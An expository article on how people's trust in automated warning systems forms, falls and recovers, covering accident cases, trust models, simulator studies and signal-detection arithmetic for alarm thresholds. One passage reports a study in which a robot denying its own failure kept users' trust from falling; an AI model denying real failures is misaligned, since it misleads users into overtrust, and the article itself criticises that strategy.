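# Calibrating human trust in automated systems: trust, reliance and the timing of warnings

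## Trust, reliance and warnings: the basic ideas

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers study how people come to depend on systems that do part of a job for them, such as autopilots, alarms and medical decision aids, and whether people depend on them as much as their performance justifies. Much of this research is about warnings, because a warning prevents an accident only if somebody acts on it. A common example is the forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is closing on the vehicle ahead.

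### One driver, four outcomes

Suppose a driver is on a busy city road in a car with a collision warning. The car in front brakes hard while she is looking at her navigation screen, the alarm sounds, and she stops in time. This is a correct alarm. A few minutes later the alarm sounds on an empty stretch of road for no reason she can find, which is a false alarm. Then a van pulls out and stops in front of her, but the alarm doesn't sound. This is a missed alarm. For the rest of the trip there is no danger and no alarm. This correct silence makes up nearly all of any ordinary journey. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a road test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning. They received about one warning per 100 miles and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles, so nearly half the warnings were apparently false.

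The driver gets a skewed picture of how well the warning system works, because she hears every false alarm, hardly notices when the system is correctly silent, and may learn that it missed a hazard only when she has a collision.

The four outcomes come from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of telling a signal from noise. Lees and Lee argue that the theory omits a distinction drivers make. Suppose an alarm sounds because the car ahead is slowing to park, and the driver has been watching it do so. She does not need the alarm, but she understands what triggered it. Lees and Lee call this an unnecessary alarm and reserve "false alarm" for one that is neither useful nor understandable to the driver. In their driving simulator, two groups had systems that were each right in 5 of 17 alarms. False alarms lowered drivers' trust and their response to later warnings, while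 unnecessary alarms supported both. The simulator's alarm rates were far higher than those on real roads, but the difference in trust between equally accurate systems is a good reason to keep the two terms separate.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Someone who is certain of the outcome, or who has nothing to lose, does not need trust.

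A system's trustworthiness is how well it performs in the conditions where people use it, regardless of what they think of it. Reliance is the user's behaviour, such as braking at the alarm or leaving the autopilot engaged. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver who believes that the alarm has usually been right trusts it, and so intends to brake when it sounds. She then brakes unless something prevents her, such as her foot being in the wrong place.

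A widely cited 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, reconcile the two definitions by treating the attitude as an input to a decision. People weigh how trustworthy a system seems against the risk they see in the situation, then decide whether to depend on it. Their everyday example of trust without reliance is a driver who says that the navigation system finds the best route at rush hour but takes the usual road anyway. Lee and See give more mundane reasons why people don't use automation they trust, such as having no time to switch it on or finding that it takes more effort than it saves.

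People can also rely on a source they doubt because it is easier to access. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions to compare how students treated answers from AI systems and from human experts. The students trusted the AI answers less but relied on them more. Social barriers held them back from using the human experts, and the AI had no such barriers. A think-aloud study cannot show how common this is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that a person may have no choice but to rely on a system.

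*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and reliance on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Trust still influences reliance, but a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing how much people rely on the automation.

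### Misuse and disuse

Reliance can go wrong in two ways, usually called misuse and disuse, terms that come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Overtrust, or more trust than the automation's performance warrants, tends to produce misuse, and undertrust tends to produce disuse.

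The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997); the NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, and it had 1,509 people aboard when it ran aground. Its autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes out, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart far enough to cut off the satellite data, and the receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning. Dead reckoning estimates a position from speed and heading, and on this ship it made no correction for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR on a display three inches high. It could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected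 one. The autopilot had no programming to detect the change, so it kept steering by positions that slid further from the truth as the voyage went on. By the NTSB's count the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours. (Lee and See, who use the same case, say 24.)

The officers had an alarm for bad position data, but it could not have sounded. It was designed to go off when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and heading inputs and agreed almost exactly. The NTSB thought the officers probably took the alarm's silence as a sign that the GPS was working. The ship also had a depth alarm, but it was still set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 metres for sea. At 3 metres it would have sounded several times, perhaps as early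 as 40 minutes before the grounding.

A second navigation receiver, which used land-based radio signals, had the right position at the grounding site, and nothing suggested that it had failed earlier. On the last evening the lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer did nothing about either report. He also told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. He testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million. Misuse is rarely the user's doing alone. The NTSB put the officers' "overreliance" first in its statement of probable cause, but it also listed poor training, the design of the bridge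 system and the second officer's failure to act.

Parasuraman and Riley call false alarms a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who set an alarm without considering the base rate, meaning how often the danger actually occurs. At worst, somebody turns the alarm off. Controllers at Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning to alert them when an aircraft on approach flew too low. It produced so many nuisance alerts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inhibited it, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident that followed. The system had covered everything within 54 nautical miles of the radar, but after the change it could give an alert only in a ring one mile wide at the outer edge. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 descended too early in rain and darkness and hit a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

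According to the investigators' conclusions in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the system as first intended would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact, enough time for the controllers to pass it on and for the crew to climb. The investigators found that the main cause was the crew's handling of the approach and that the inhibited warning was a contributing factor. This is a slightly unusual case of disuse because the agency responsible for the alarm had inhibited it before the controllers could choose whether to heed it.

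However, disuse does not rise steadily with the rate of false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people ignored the cues whether the system was fairly reliable or not. It cites other simulator studies in which drivers obeyed collision warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

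Lee and See judge whether someone's trust is appropriate by comparing it with the system's capability in three ways. One is calibration, which is how closely the two match. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. High trust is therefore not a fault in itself. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

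Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision warning catches 95 of every 100 dangers in dry daylight and 60 of every 100 in heavy rain. A driver who expects it to catch 90 in daylight and 85 in rain has poor resolution, because her trust drops by only 5 points when capability drops by 35. She is nearly right about the system in dry daylight but badly overtrusts it in the rain.

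Lee and See divide the specificity of trust into two kinds. Functional specificity means that trust follows a particular function or mode rather than the machine as a whole, and temporal specificity means that it follows changes from moment to moment. A driver who likes her car's lane-keeping has learned nothing from it about how well the collision warning works. The *Royal Majesty* is mostly a failure of temporal specificity. The officers' general opinion of GPS may well have been fair, but it stopped being fair 52 minutes into that voyage and they trusted GPS as much as before.

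Wisniewski and colleagues object that this account leaves out the risk of managing without the system. They give the example of a commuter who correctly judges the quality of his outdated navigation system but underrates his own ability to find a way through the traffic. He may follow the system's poor advice, which would be a mistake even though his trust is calibrated in Lee and See's sense. The objection seems right, and it means that calibrated trust makes good reliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

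### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is responding as if there is danger when the alarm sounds, and reliance is acting as if there is no danger when no alarm sounds. Because "reliance" also has a more general meaning, from here on "reliance on silence" refers to Meyer's second response, and "reliance" alone means any behaviour that depends on the system.

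A person can comply with alarms without relying on silence, or the reverse. A driver who brakes at every alarm but never takes her eyes off the road shows full compliance and no reliance on silence. Another driver has stopped reacting to the beeps, yet glances at his phone for longer because he expects the car to warn him of danger. Whether compliance is justified depends on how often an alarm means danger, while the case for relying on silence depends on how often silence means safety. People adjust to these rates only partly. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer had students detect visual signals with the help of a warning indicator. The students took some account of how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment.

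Relying on silence is also hazardous because silence alone doesn't show whether an alarm has found nothing wrong or cannot go off. The *Royal Majesty* is a good example.

### Inside a collision warning, and what its designer has to decide

A forward collision warning system uses sensors, usually radar, a camera or both, to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Software uses those measurements to estimate urgency, commonly as time to collision, which is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present motion. When the estimate crosses a set limit, the car sounds a tone, lights a symbol or shakes the seat or steering wheel. Errors can occur at each step. Lees and Lee mention alarms set off by vehicles in the next lane, by roadside objects and by clutter on curves. A warning sound also has to be audible over background noise. Lees and Lee's simulator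 played a 2.1-second sound at 71 decibels over background noise of 59 decibels, in line with advice to keep alerts 10 to 15 decibels louder than the background.

Many cars now pair the warning with automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that carmakers have met their pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. The driver's response to the warning still matters, because a driver who brakes early enough makes the emergency stop unnecessary.

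The designer has to choose a threshold, which is the amount of evidence of danger needed to sound the alarm. A low threshold catches more dangers but produces more false alarms. The designer also has to choose how early to warn. An earlier warning leaves more time to brake, but it also sounds in more situations that the driver would have handled without help.

Instructions matter because they change what counts as an error. Lees and Lee point out that the same system could be presented as a warning of potential threats or only of imminent collisions, and a driver who expects warnings only of imminent collisions will find many alarms about potential threats pointless. The designer also needs a way to measure whether trust matches the system's performance. Patton and Wickens found only a weak link between trust ratings and behaviour, so asking drivers is not enough.

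Someone has to keep monitoring a system after it goes into service. Investigators of the Flight 801 crash at Guam judged the FAA's quality assurance for the altitude warning inadequate, and the warning was still inhibited on the night of the crash.

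## How trust rises, falls and recovers with experience

A driver who has just bought a car with a collision warning knows little about the system except what the manual and the salesman told her. If it warns her once every 100 miles, as in the road test that Lees and Lee cite, she will have heard about a hundred alarms after 10,000 miles. Researchers have tried to work out what her trust is based on at each point, how much an error reduces it, and whether it recovers.

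### What trust rests on

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed, in research on couples, that trust in a partner rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. In 1987 Bonnie Muir applied all three to machines. Jieun Lee (2020) defines them in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Predictability is how consistently the machine acts in a given situation. Dependability is how far a person can count on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that the machine will cope with future situations for which the person has no evidence yet. For example, a driver who has never used her collision warning in fog, but expects it to work there, has faith in it.

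Lee and Moray (1992) recast these as performance, process and purpose. Lee and See describe performance as what the automation does, process as how it works, and purpose as why its designers built it. A driver can know a lot about one and nothing about another. For example, she may have heard fifty correct alarms without knowing that the sensor is a camera, which low sun can dazzle. Lee and See argue that trust is sturdier when it rests on several of these grounds than on only one.

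Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order as trust between partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. When Muir and Moray tested this in 1996 with a simulated pasteurization plant, they found the reverse. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and then predictability. Lee and See sensibly attribute this to the operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything. On this view, people base their trust on whatever information they have, rather than moving through the three grounds in stages.

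The reversed order has not held up well either. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the plant for *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that dependability predicted trust best throughout. That experiment had only 12 participants. It is part of Jieun Lee's thesis, in which dependability was also generally the best predictor in a driving simulator and among a group of engineering students. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s. Another possible explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. The dependability item asked how far participants could "count on the pump to do its job", which is nearly the same as asking whether they trusted it, so a close match between the two answers would not be very informative.

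### Faults in a simulated juice plant

Much of what researchers believe about faults and recovery comes from Lee and Moray's experiments. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes their 1992 experiment, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Some faults were transient and others continued from trial to trial.

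In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reports that transient and continuing faults both affected operators' trust over several trials. After a transient fault, trust fell and then gradually returned. With a continuing fault, trust fell until the operators understood the problem and had learned to work around it. A fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in others that worked independently.

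Lee and Moray described these movements with a time-series model, which predicts each trust rating from the current trial and the one before:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, F is the fault, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial. As an invented example, suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 3 points. If the other carry-over terms are left out, trust is still 1.8 points lower after one trial, 1.1 after two and 0.6 after three.

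The model goes back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit, as Raeth and Reising (1998) explain in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing in the model explains why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and point out that anyone using it elsewhere has to redefine performance and faults. Both criticisms seem fair, and the equation is better treated as a good description of one experiment than as a law of trust.

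It also doesn't explain why trust recovered only partly in the experiment. If performance returns to normal, the loss in the example shrinks towards zero, so trust should eventually recover completely. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automation working, so they had little reason to change their minds.

Lee and See also report that a small, unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large but constant one, since people can learn to correct for a constant error. Jieun Lee's experiments give this less support, because whether a simulated pump ran a constant 10% too fast or varied at random had only a small effect on trust.

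Lee and Moray's 1994 paper examined why operators switched to manual control. They found that operators compared their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in running the plant by hand. High self-confidence and low trust led towards manual control, and the opposite combination led towards automation. According to John Lee's dissertation, a model of this choice explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used automatic control, depending on which of the plant's three controllers was involved. The model also included each operator's own bias towards one form of control, so trust and self-confidence do not account for all of the explained variance.

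People also weigh trust against self-confidence outside the plant. Lee and See cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be badly calibrated. In another experiment they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed equally well.

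### False and missed alarms on a simulated freeway

A driver with a collision warning still does the driving herself, whereas the plant operators handed over a task. She has to decide whether to brake at once or look first when the alarm sounds, and how closely to watch the road the rest of the time. *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002) examined both decisions.

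The participants were 17 employees of the Japan Automobile Research Institute, who drove in its simulator. Each driver followed a car at 80 km/h along a straight freeway with no other traffic. The car ahead braked hard once in every trial, at a random moment. Each driver did 15 trials of about three minutes each and rated trust on a ten-point scale.

Eight of the drivers received false alarms in trials 7 to 9 and correct alarms in the other twelve trials. Their trust fell during the false alarms and was still lower in trials 10 to 15 than in the first six trials. They took longest to brake after an alarm in trials 7 to 9, and still took longer in the last six trials than in the first six. All these differences from the first six trials were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

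The last six trials are more informative than trials 7 to 9, because braking slowly for a correct alarm several trials after the fault has gone is a real problem. Slow braking in trials 7 to 9 may have been a reasonable response to false alarms, since the paper does not make clear whether the reaction times were for those or for the genuine alarms in the same trials.

The other nine drivers had six trials with a working alarm, then missed alarms in trials 7 to 9. The car ahead braked as usual but no alarm sounded, so Abe and colleagues timed the drivers from the moment that car began to slow. The drivers were slowest to brake in these three trials. They braked later than they did in three final trials with no warning system at all (t(8) = 5.10, p < 0.01). After only six trials with a working alarm, or about 18 minutes of driving, they had come to take silence as a sign that they didn't need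 to brake.

Drivers who had trusted the system more in the early trials tended to have longer delays, with one exception. Abe and colleagues conclude that excessive trust may slow a driver's response when an alarm fails, but nine drivers are very few to support this. The paper's definition of the delay is also odd, because it uses trials 1 to 5, before any alarm had failed. Trust fell further after missed alarms than after false ones, though this does not show which error does more harm overall.

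The small sample is not the only weakness:

- No group drove all 15 trials with a perfect system, so tiredness could explain some of the slower braking at the end.
- The trials without a system always came last. By then the drivers had had the most practice, and three missed alarms had given them a good reason to watch the car ahead. Both would exaggerate the difference between a silent system and none.
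- The main analyses count each trial as independent, although the same eight or nine people produced all of them. This makes the results look more certain than they are.
- The same statistic, F(2,117) = 17.32, appears for two different tests, which suggests a misprint.

The comparison between a silent system and no system uses one difference per driver, so it avoids the problem of independence, but the order of the trials still affects it. The experiment shows reasonably well that false alarms and missed alarms can change how people drive within an hour, but it is a poor guide to the size of those changes.

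### A model to work through by hand

A computational model makes it easier to see what would count as slow recovery. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) represents trust with two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. Trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and predicted trust is its mean, α / (α + β).

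In one of their illustrations, Guo and Yang give a success a weight of 20 and a failure a weight of 50. Suppose a driver starts with α = 60 and β = 40 (invented values), and her collision warning then gets ten situations right and one wrong.

| After | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.600 |
| 1st success | 80 | 40 | 0.667 |
| 2nd success | 100 | 40 | 0.714 |
| 5th success | 160 | 40 | 0.800 |
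| 10th success | 260 | 40 | 0.867 |
| Failure | 260 | 90 | 0.743 |

The first success raises her trust by 0.067 and the tenth by less than 0.01, because each new success is a smaller part of a growing total. The failure then lowers it by 0.124, back to roughly where it was after three successes. She needs 17 more successes in a row to pass her previous high.

If the failure comes first, her trust drops to 0.400, and the ten successes then raise it to 0.743, the same final value as before. The order of events changes her trust along the way but not its final level.

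In the long run, for a system with a constant reliability r, predicted trust settles at

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight).

With equal weights this is r. With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time ends up at only 0.78. Guo and Yang found that most of their participants gave failures more weight than successes. If a trust rating can be read as an estimate of reliability, which is far from certain, people who do this will slightly undertrust a good system however long they use it.

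Less attractively, the model also makes trust slow to fall after a long run of successes. After 100 straight successes the driver's trust is 0.98, and a failure lowers it by only 0.02. If the system then failed every time, it would take 41 failures to bring her trust below one half. In Lee and Moray's model, by contrast, a fault lowers an experienced user's trust as much as a new user's. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the machine's ability stays constant. This is a poor assumption for equipment like the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS, which worked until its cable came apart.

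The model was tested on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. It used each person's first ten ratings and then one more every ten trials. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model, which is a good result for a simple tally. However, the model requires a record of whether the machine succeeded on every trial. Drivers rarely have this information, since they hardly notice when a collision warning is correctly silent.

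Trust is commonly said to be slow to build and quick to lose. In the table, the failure lowered trust thirteen times as much as the success just before it had raised it, but it removed less than half of what the ten successes had added together. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation whose rules made each failure count for more than each success. Total losses were still smaller than total gains when the simulated teams could repair trust. A simulation is not evidence about people, but it shows that a large loss per failure need not mean a large loss overall.

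### Differences between people, and attempts at repair

Some people's trust does not follow the curve. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed the model; oscillators, whose trust swung widely; and disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same groups among 130 people who used a threat detector that was right between 62% and 70% of the time. The disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Their low trust may have been reasonable, since 36 of the detector's 44 danger alerts were false at the lowest reliability.

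Chung and Yang predicted people's types from seven personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. Their disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and to have low expectations of the technology's performance. The disbelievers in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) also expected significantly less of automation than the other two groups did.

Other researchers have tried to speed up recovery by having the machine apologise for a failure or explain it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people chose between sending a robot to make a delivery by itself and controlling it by hand. Long explanations did the most to restore trust after a failure, while denying the failure did the most to prevent trust from falling. Trust that survives because a robot denied a real failure may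 be overtrust, which is a good reason not to judge a repair strategy by how much trust it preserves. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that research on repair has mostly compared how much trust each strategy restores and has paid less attention to how trust changes over time.

### Complacency and early disuse

Over a longer period, experience can lead people to trust automation too much or too little. Long use without errors can lead to complacency, in which people stop checking automation closely enough to catch its failures. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it. People who check less often also notice fewer faults, so their trust can keep growing.

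The laboratory evidence for complacency is fairly strong when people are busy. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which highly reliable automation combined with several other tasks led people to miss its failures. In an earlier study, people who only had to monitor the automation caught almost all of them. Later experiments had the same result with experienced pilots and with rare faults, so complacency doesn't seem to be just a product of inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults. Giving the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes was a partial remedy, and they were substantially better at detecting failures afterwards.

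It is less clear that too much trust causes people to miss failures. Neville Moray argued that checking a reliable machine only occasionally can be the best use of limited attention, even if it means missing a few failures. Personality does not explain much either, since high scorers on the complacency scale caught more failures than low scorers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Busy people using reliable automation seem likely to miss failures whatever their general attitude to machines.

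Early errors can have the opposite effect. Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which automation that began with low reliability earned less trust and less use even after it had improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. Guo and Yang's tally can't reproduce this, because its final level doesn't depend on the order of successes and failures.

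The missing factor is probably the user's choice of whether to use the automation. Someone who gives up on it after a few early faults never sees its later successes, so they can't restore her trust. Lee and See think this could magnify small differences in people's initial trust. An operator who starts with slightly more trust uses the automation, sees it work and trusts it more, while one who starts with slightly less takes manual control and never sees it work.

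Collision warnings should be less prone to this, because a driver who ignores the alarm still hears it and can notice when it was right. But Abe and colleagues' drivers heard six correct alarms after the false ones, and their trust still had not fully recovered. So being unable to see the automation work can't fully explain slow recovery. Fifteen trials may have been too few. In the tally, with the same weights and starting values as before, six successes bring trust to 0.82, three failures cut it to 0.49, and six more successes restore it only to 0.61. That driver's trust would eventually recover, but an experiment that stopped at trial 15 could not distinguish her slow recovery from permanent damage.

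In other experiments, trust recovered fully. Jieun Lee cites a 2019 study by Kraus and colleagues in which trust in an automated car kept rising with experience, except for a dip right after the car prompted the driver to take over. In Lee's own experiments, trust also recovered once the machine was working without errors.

The case that failures do lasting damage to trust is therefore strongest where people can stop using the automation, and much weaker where they keep seeing it perform well. Like an operator running the plant by hand, a driver who switches off her collision warning after a bad first week gets no new evidence about the system, even if a software update has since fixed it.

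## Working out how often a warning should be obeyed

The drivers in Abe and colleagues' experiment braked more slowly after a few false alarms. Whether this was a mistake depends on how likely danger was when the alarm sounded, and on how much worse it is to ignore a real danger than to brake for nothing. Trust ratings measure neither. But with a few numbers about the system and the road, researchers can use simple arithmetic to work out what a sensible driver would do, and compare actual drivers' trust with that.

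### Hit rates, false-alarm rates and thresholds

Evidence of danger is usually ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and wrongly diagnose some healthy ones. Collision warnings based on time to collision have the same problem, because that time gets short before a crash but also when the car ahead is about to turn off the road.

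Signal detection theory describes a warning system by two rates. The hit rate is the proportion of dangers for which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of safe situations in which it sounds. The false-alarm rate also includes unnecessary alarms.

Lowering the threshold for a warning raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders more tests when the chance of breast cancer is at least 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she orders them at 2% instead, she catches 95 cancers but wrongly flags 50 healthy women.

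Sensitivity is how well the system tells danger from safety, wherever the threshold is. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. If the evidence follows one bell curve in safety and another of the same width in danger, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. A better sensor increases d′, while a new threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. (In medicine, confusingly, "sensitivity" means the hit rate.)

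### From the hit rate to the chance of danger

A driver who hears an alarm doesn't need to know how often dangers set it off. She needs to know how often an alarm means danger, which is its positive predictive value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that danger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with another vehicle, and that her system has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. A million encounters would then look like this:

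| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms are real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer without the table. Call the base rate p, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The probability of danger with an alarm is pH, and the probability of an alarm without danger is (1 − p)F. The positive predictive value is the first as a proportion of both:

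PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The same reasoning for silence gives the negative predictive value, the probability of safety when no alarm sounds:

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / ((1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H))

In the example this is 99.9999%, since only one silence in about a million comes with a danger.

Improving the hit rate barely raises the share of alarms that are real above 9%, because danger is rare and nearly all the opportunities for error are in safe situations. Even a system that caught every danger would have only 100 real alarms in 1,100. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.0001, leaves 99 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 50% are real.

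Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this argument to cars when such systems were new. Cheap, reliable radars and good detection algorithms already allowed designers to combine a high detection rate with a low false-alarm rate. They showed that even then, only a small proportion of alarms could be real, because collisions are so rare. They also noted that experience with other technologies had confirmed that drivers dislike false warnings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, had made a similar point about automatic detectors in general, including very sensitive ones. The detector in the example has an extremely good d′ of 5.4, yet 91% of its alarms are false.

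People easily confuse the hit rate with the predictive value. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the alarms are real. Someone who hears that the scanner is "95% accurate" is likely to expect that share to be closer to 95%.

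### When a mostly false alarm deserves a response

A 9% chance of danger may be quite enough to justify braking. Let a needless response cost 1 unit, and let ignoring a real danger cost 100 units more than responding to it would have. If the probability of danger is P, responding pays when

100 × P > 1 × (1 − P)

which means when P is above 1/101, or about 1%. A driver who brakes for all 1,099 alarms in the table pays 1,000 units for needless braking. If she ignores them all, she pays 9,900 units for the 99 real dangers. She should therefore brake every time, although she will usually be braking for nothing. With these rates, braking is worthwhile as long as a missed danger costs more than about ten times as much as a needless response.

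The alarms all look the same to the security officer, so if one is worth checking, they all are. Du and colleagues say that, leaving costs aside, he needs to check only 16 bags for every 100 alarms. But he can't know which 16 contain a threat until he has looked, and if he chose 16 at random, he would find two or three of the threats.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe this all-or-nothing policy as the rational choice for someone with no other information, though many people instead respond to about the same proportion of alarms as they expect to be real. In the example, braking for a random 9% of alarms would lose about 9,100 units, nearly as many as ignoring them all.

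### Where to put the threshold

The designer can use the same costs to choose the threshold. The calculation is easiest with odds and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is in danger than in safety, and Bayes' theorem then becomes a multiplication:

odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before any evidence, the odds of danger in the example are 1 to 9,999. Responding pays once they reach 1 to 100. The alarm should therefore sound when the sensor's evidence is at least 9,999 / 100, or about 100, times likelier in danger than in safety. In general,

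best threshold = (probability of safety / probability of danger) × (cost of a needless response / cost of a miss)

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this result in 1954. Swets and colleagues give a version that includes the benefits of correct decisions as well as the harm from wrong ones, which makes no difference here because the 100 units already measure the gap between the two. The threshold is much lower for common dangers. In a medical screening example from the National Academies, 10% of people have the disease and a false positive does a tenth as much harm as finding a true case does good, so the best threshold is 0.9.

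By this standard, the alarm in the example goes off too easily. If its evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, its error rates imply a threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 8. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the alarms that barely cross this threshold signal real danger, yet the driver hears the same tone for them as for alarms based on strong evidence. Raising the threshold to 100 would increase missed dangers from 1 to about 3 per million encounters and cut false alarms from 1,000 to about 190. The total harm from errors would fall from 1,100 units to about 500, and a third of the alarms would be real.

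The best threshold is very sensitive to the assumed costs. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, compare three settings of a pedestrian warning, using invented figures for 100 miles of driving with ten real threats:

- The strictest setting misses two threats, gives two false alarms and costs $456,000.
- The middle setting misses one, gives three false alarms and costs $278,000.
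- The most lenient misses 0.1 on average, gives 20 false alarms and costs $439,800.

The middle setting is cheapest only because they assume that a bus hits a pedestrian after 1% of false alarms, ten times the rate for correct alarms. If the rate were 0.1% for both, the lenient setting would cost about $80,000 and easily be the cheapest.

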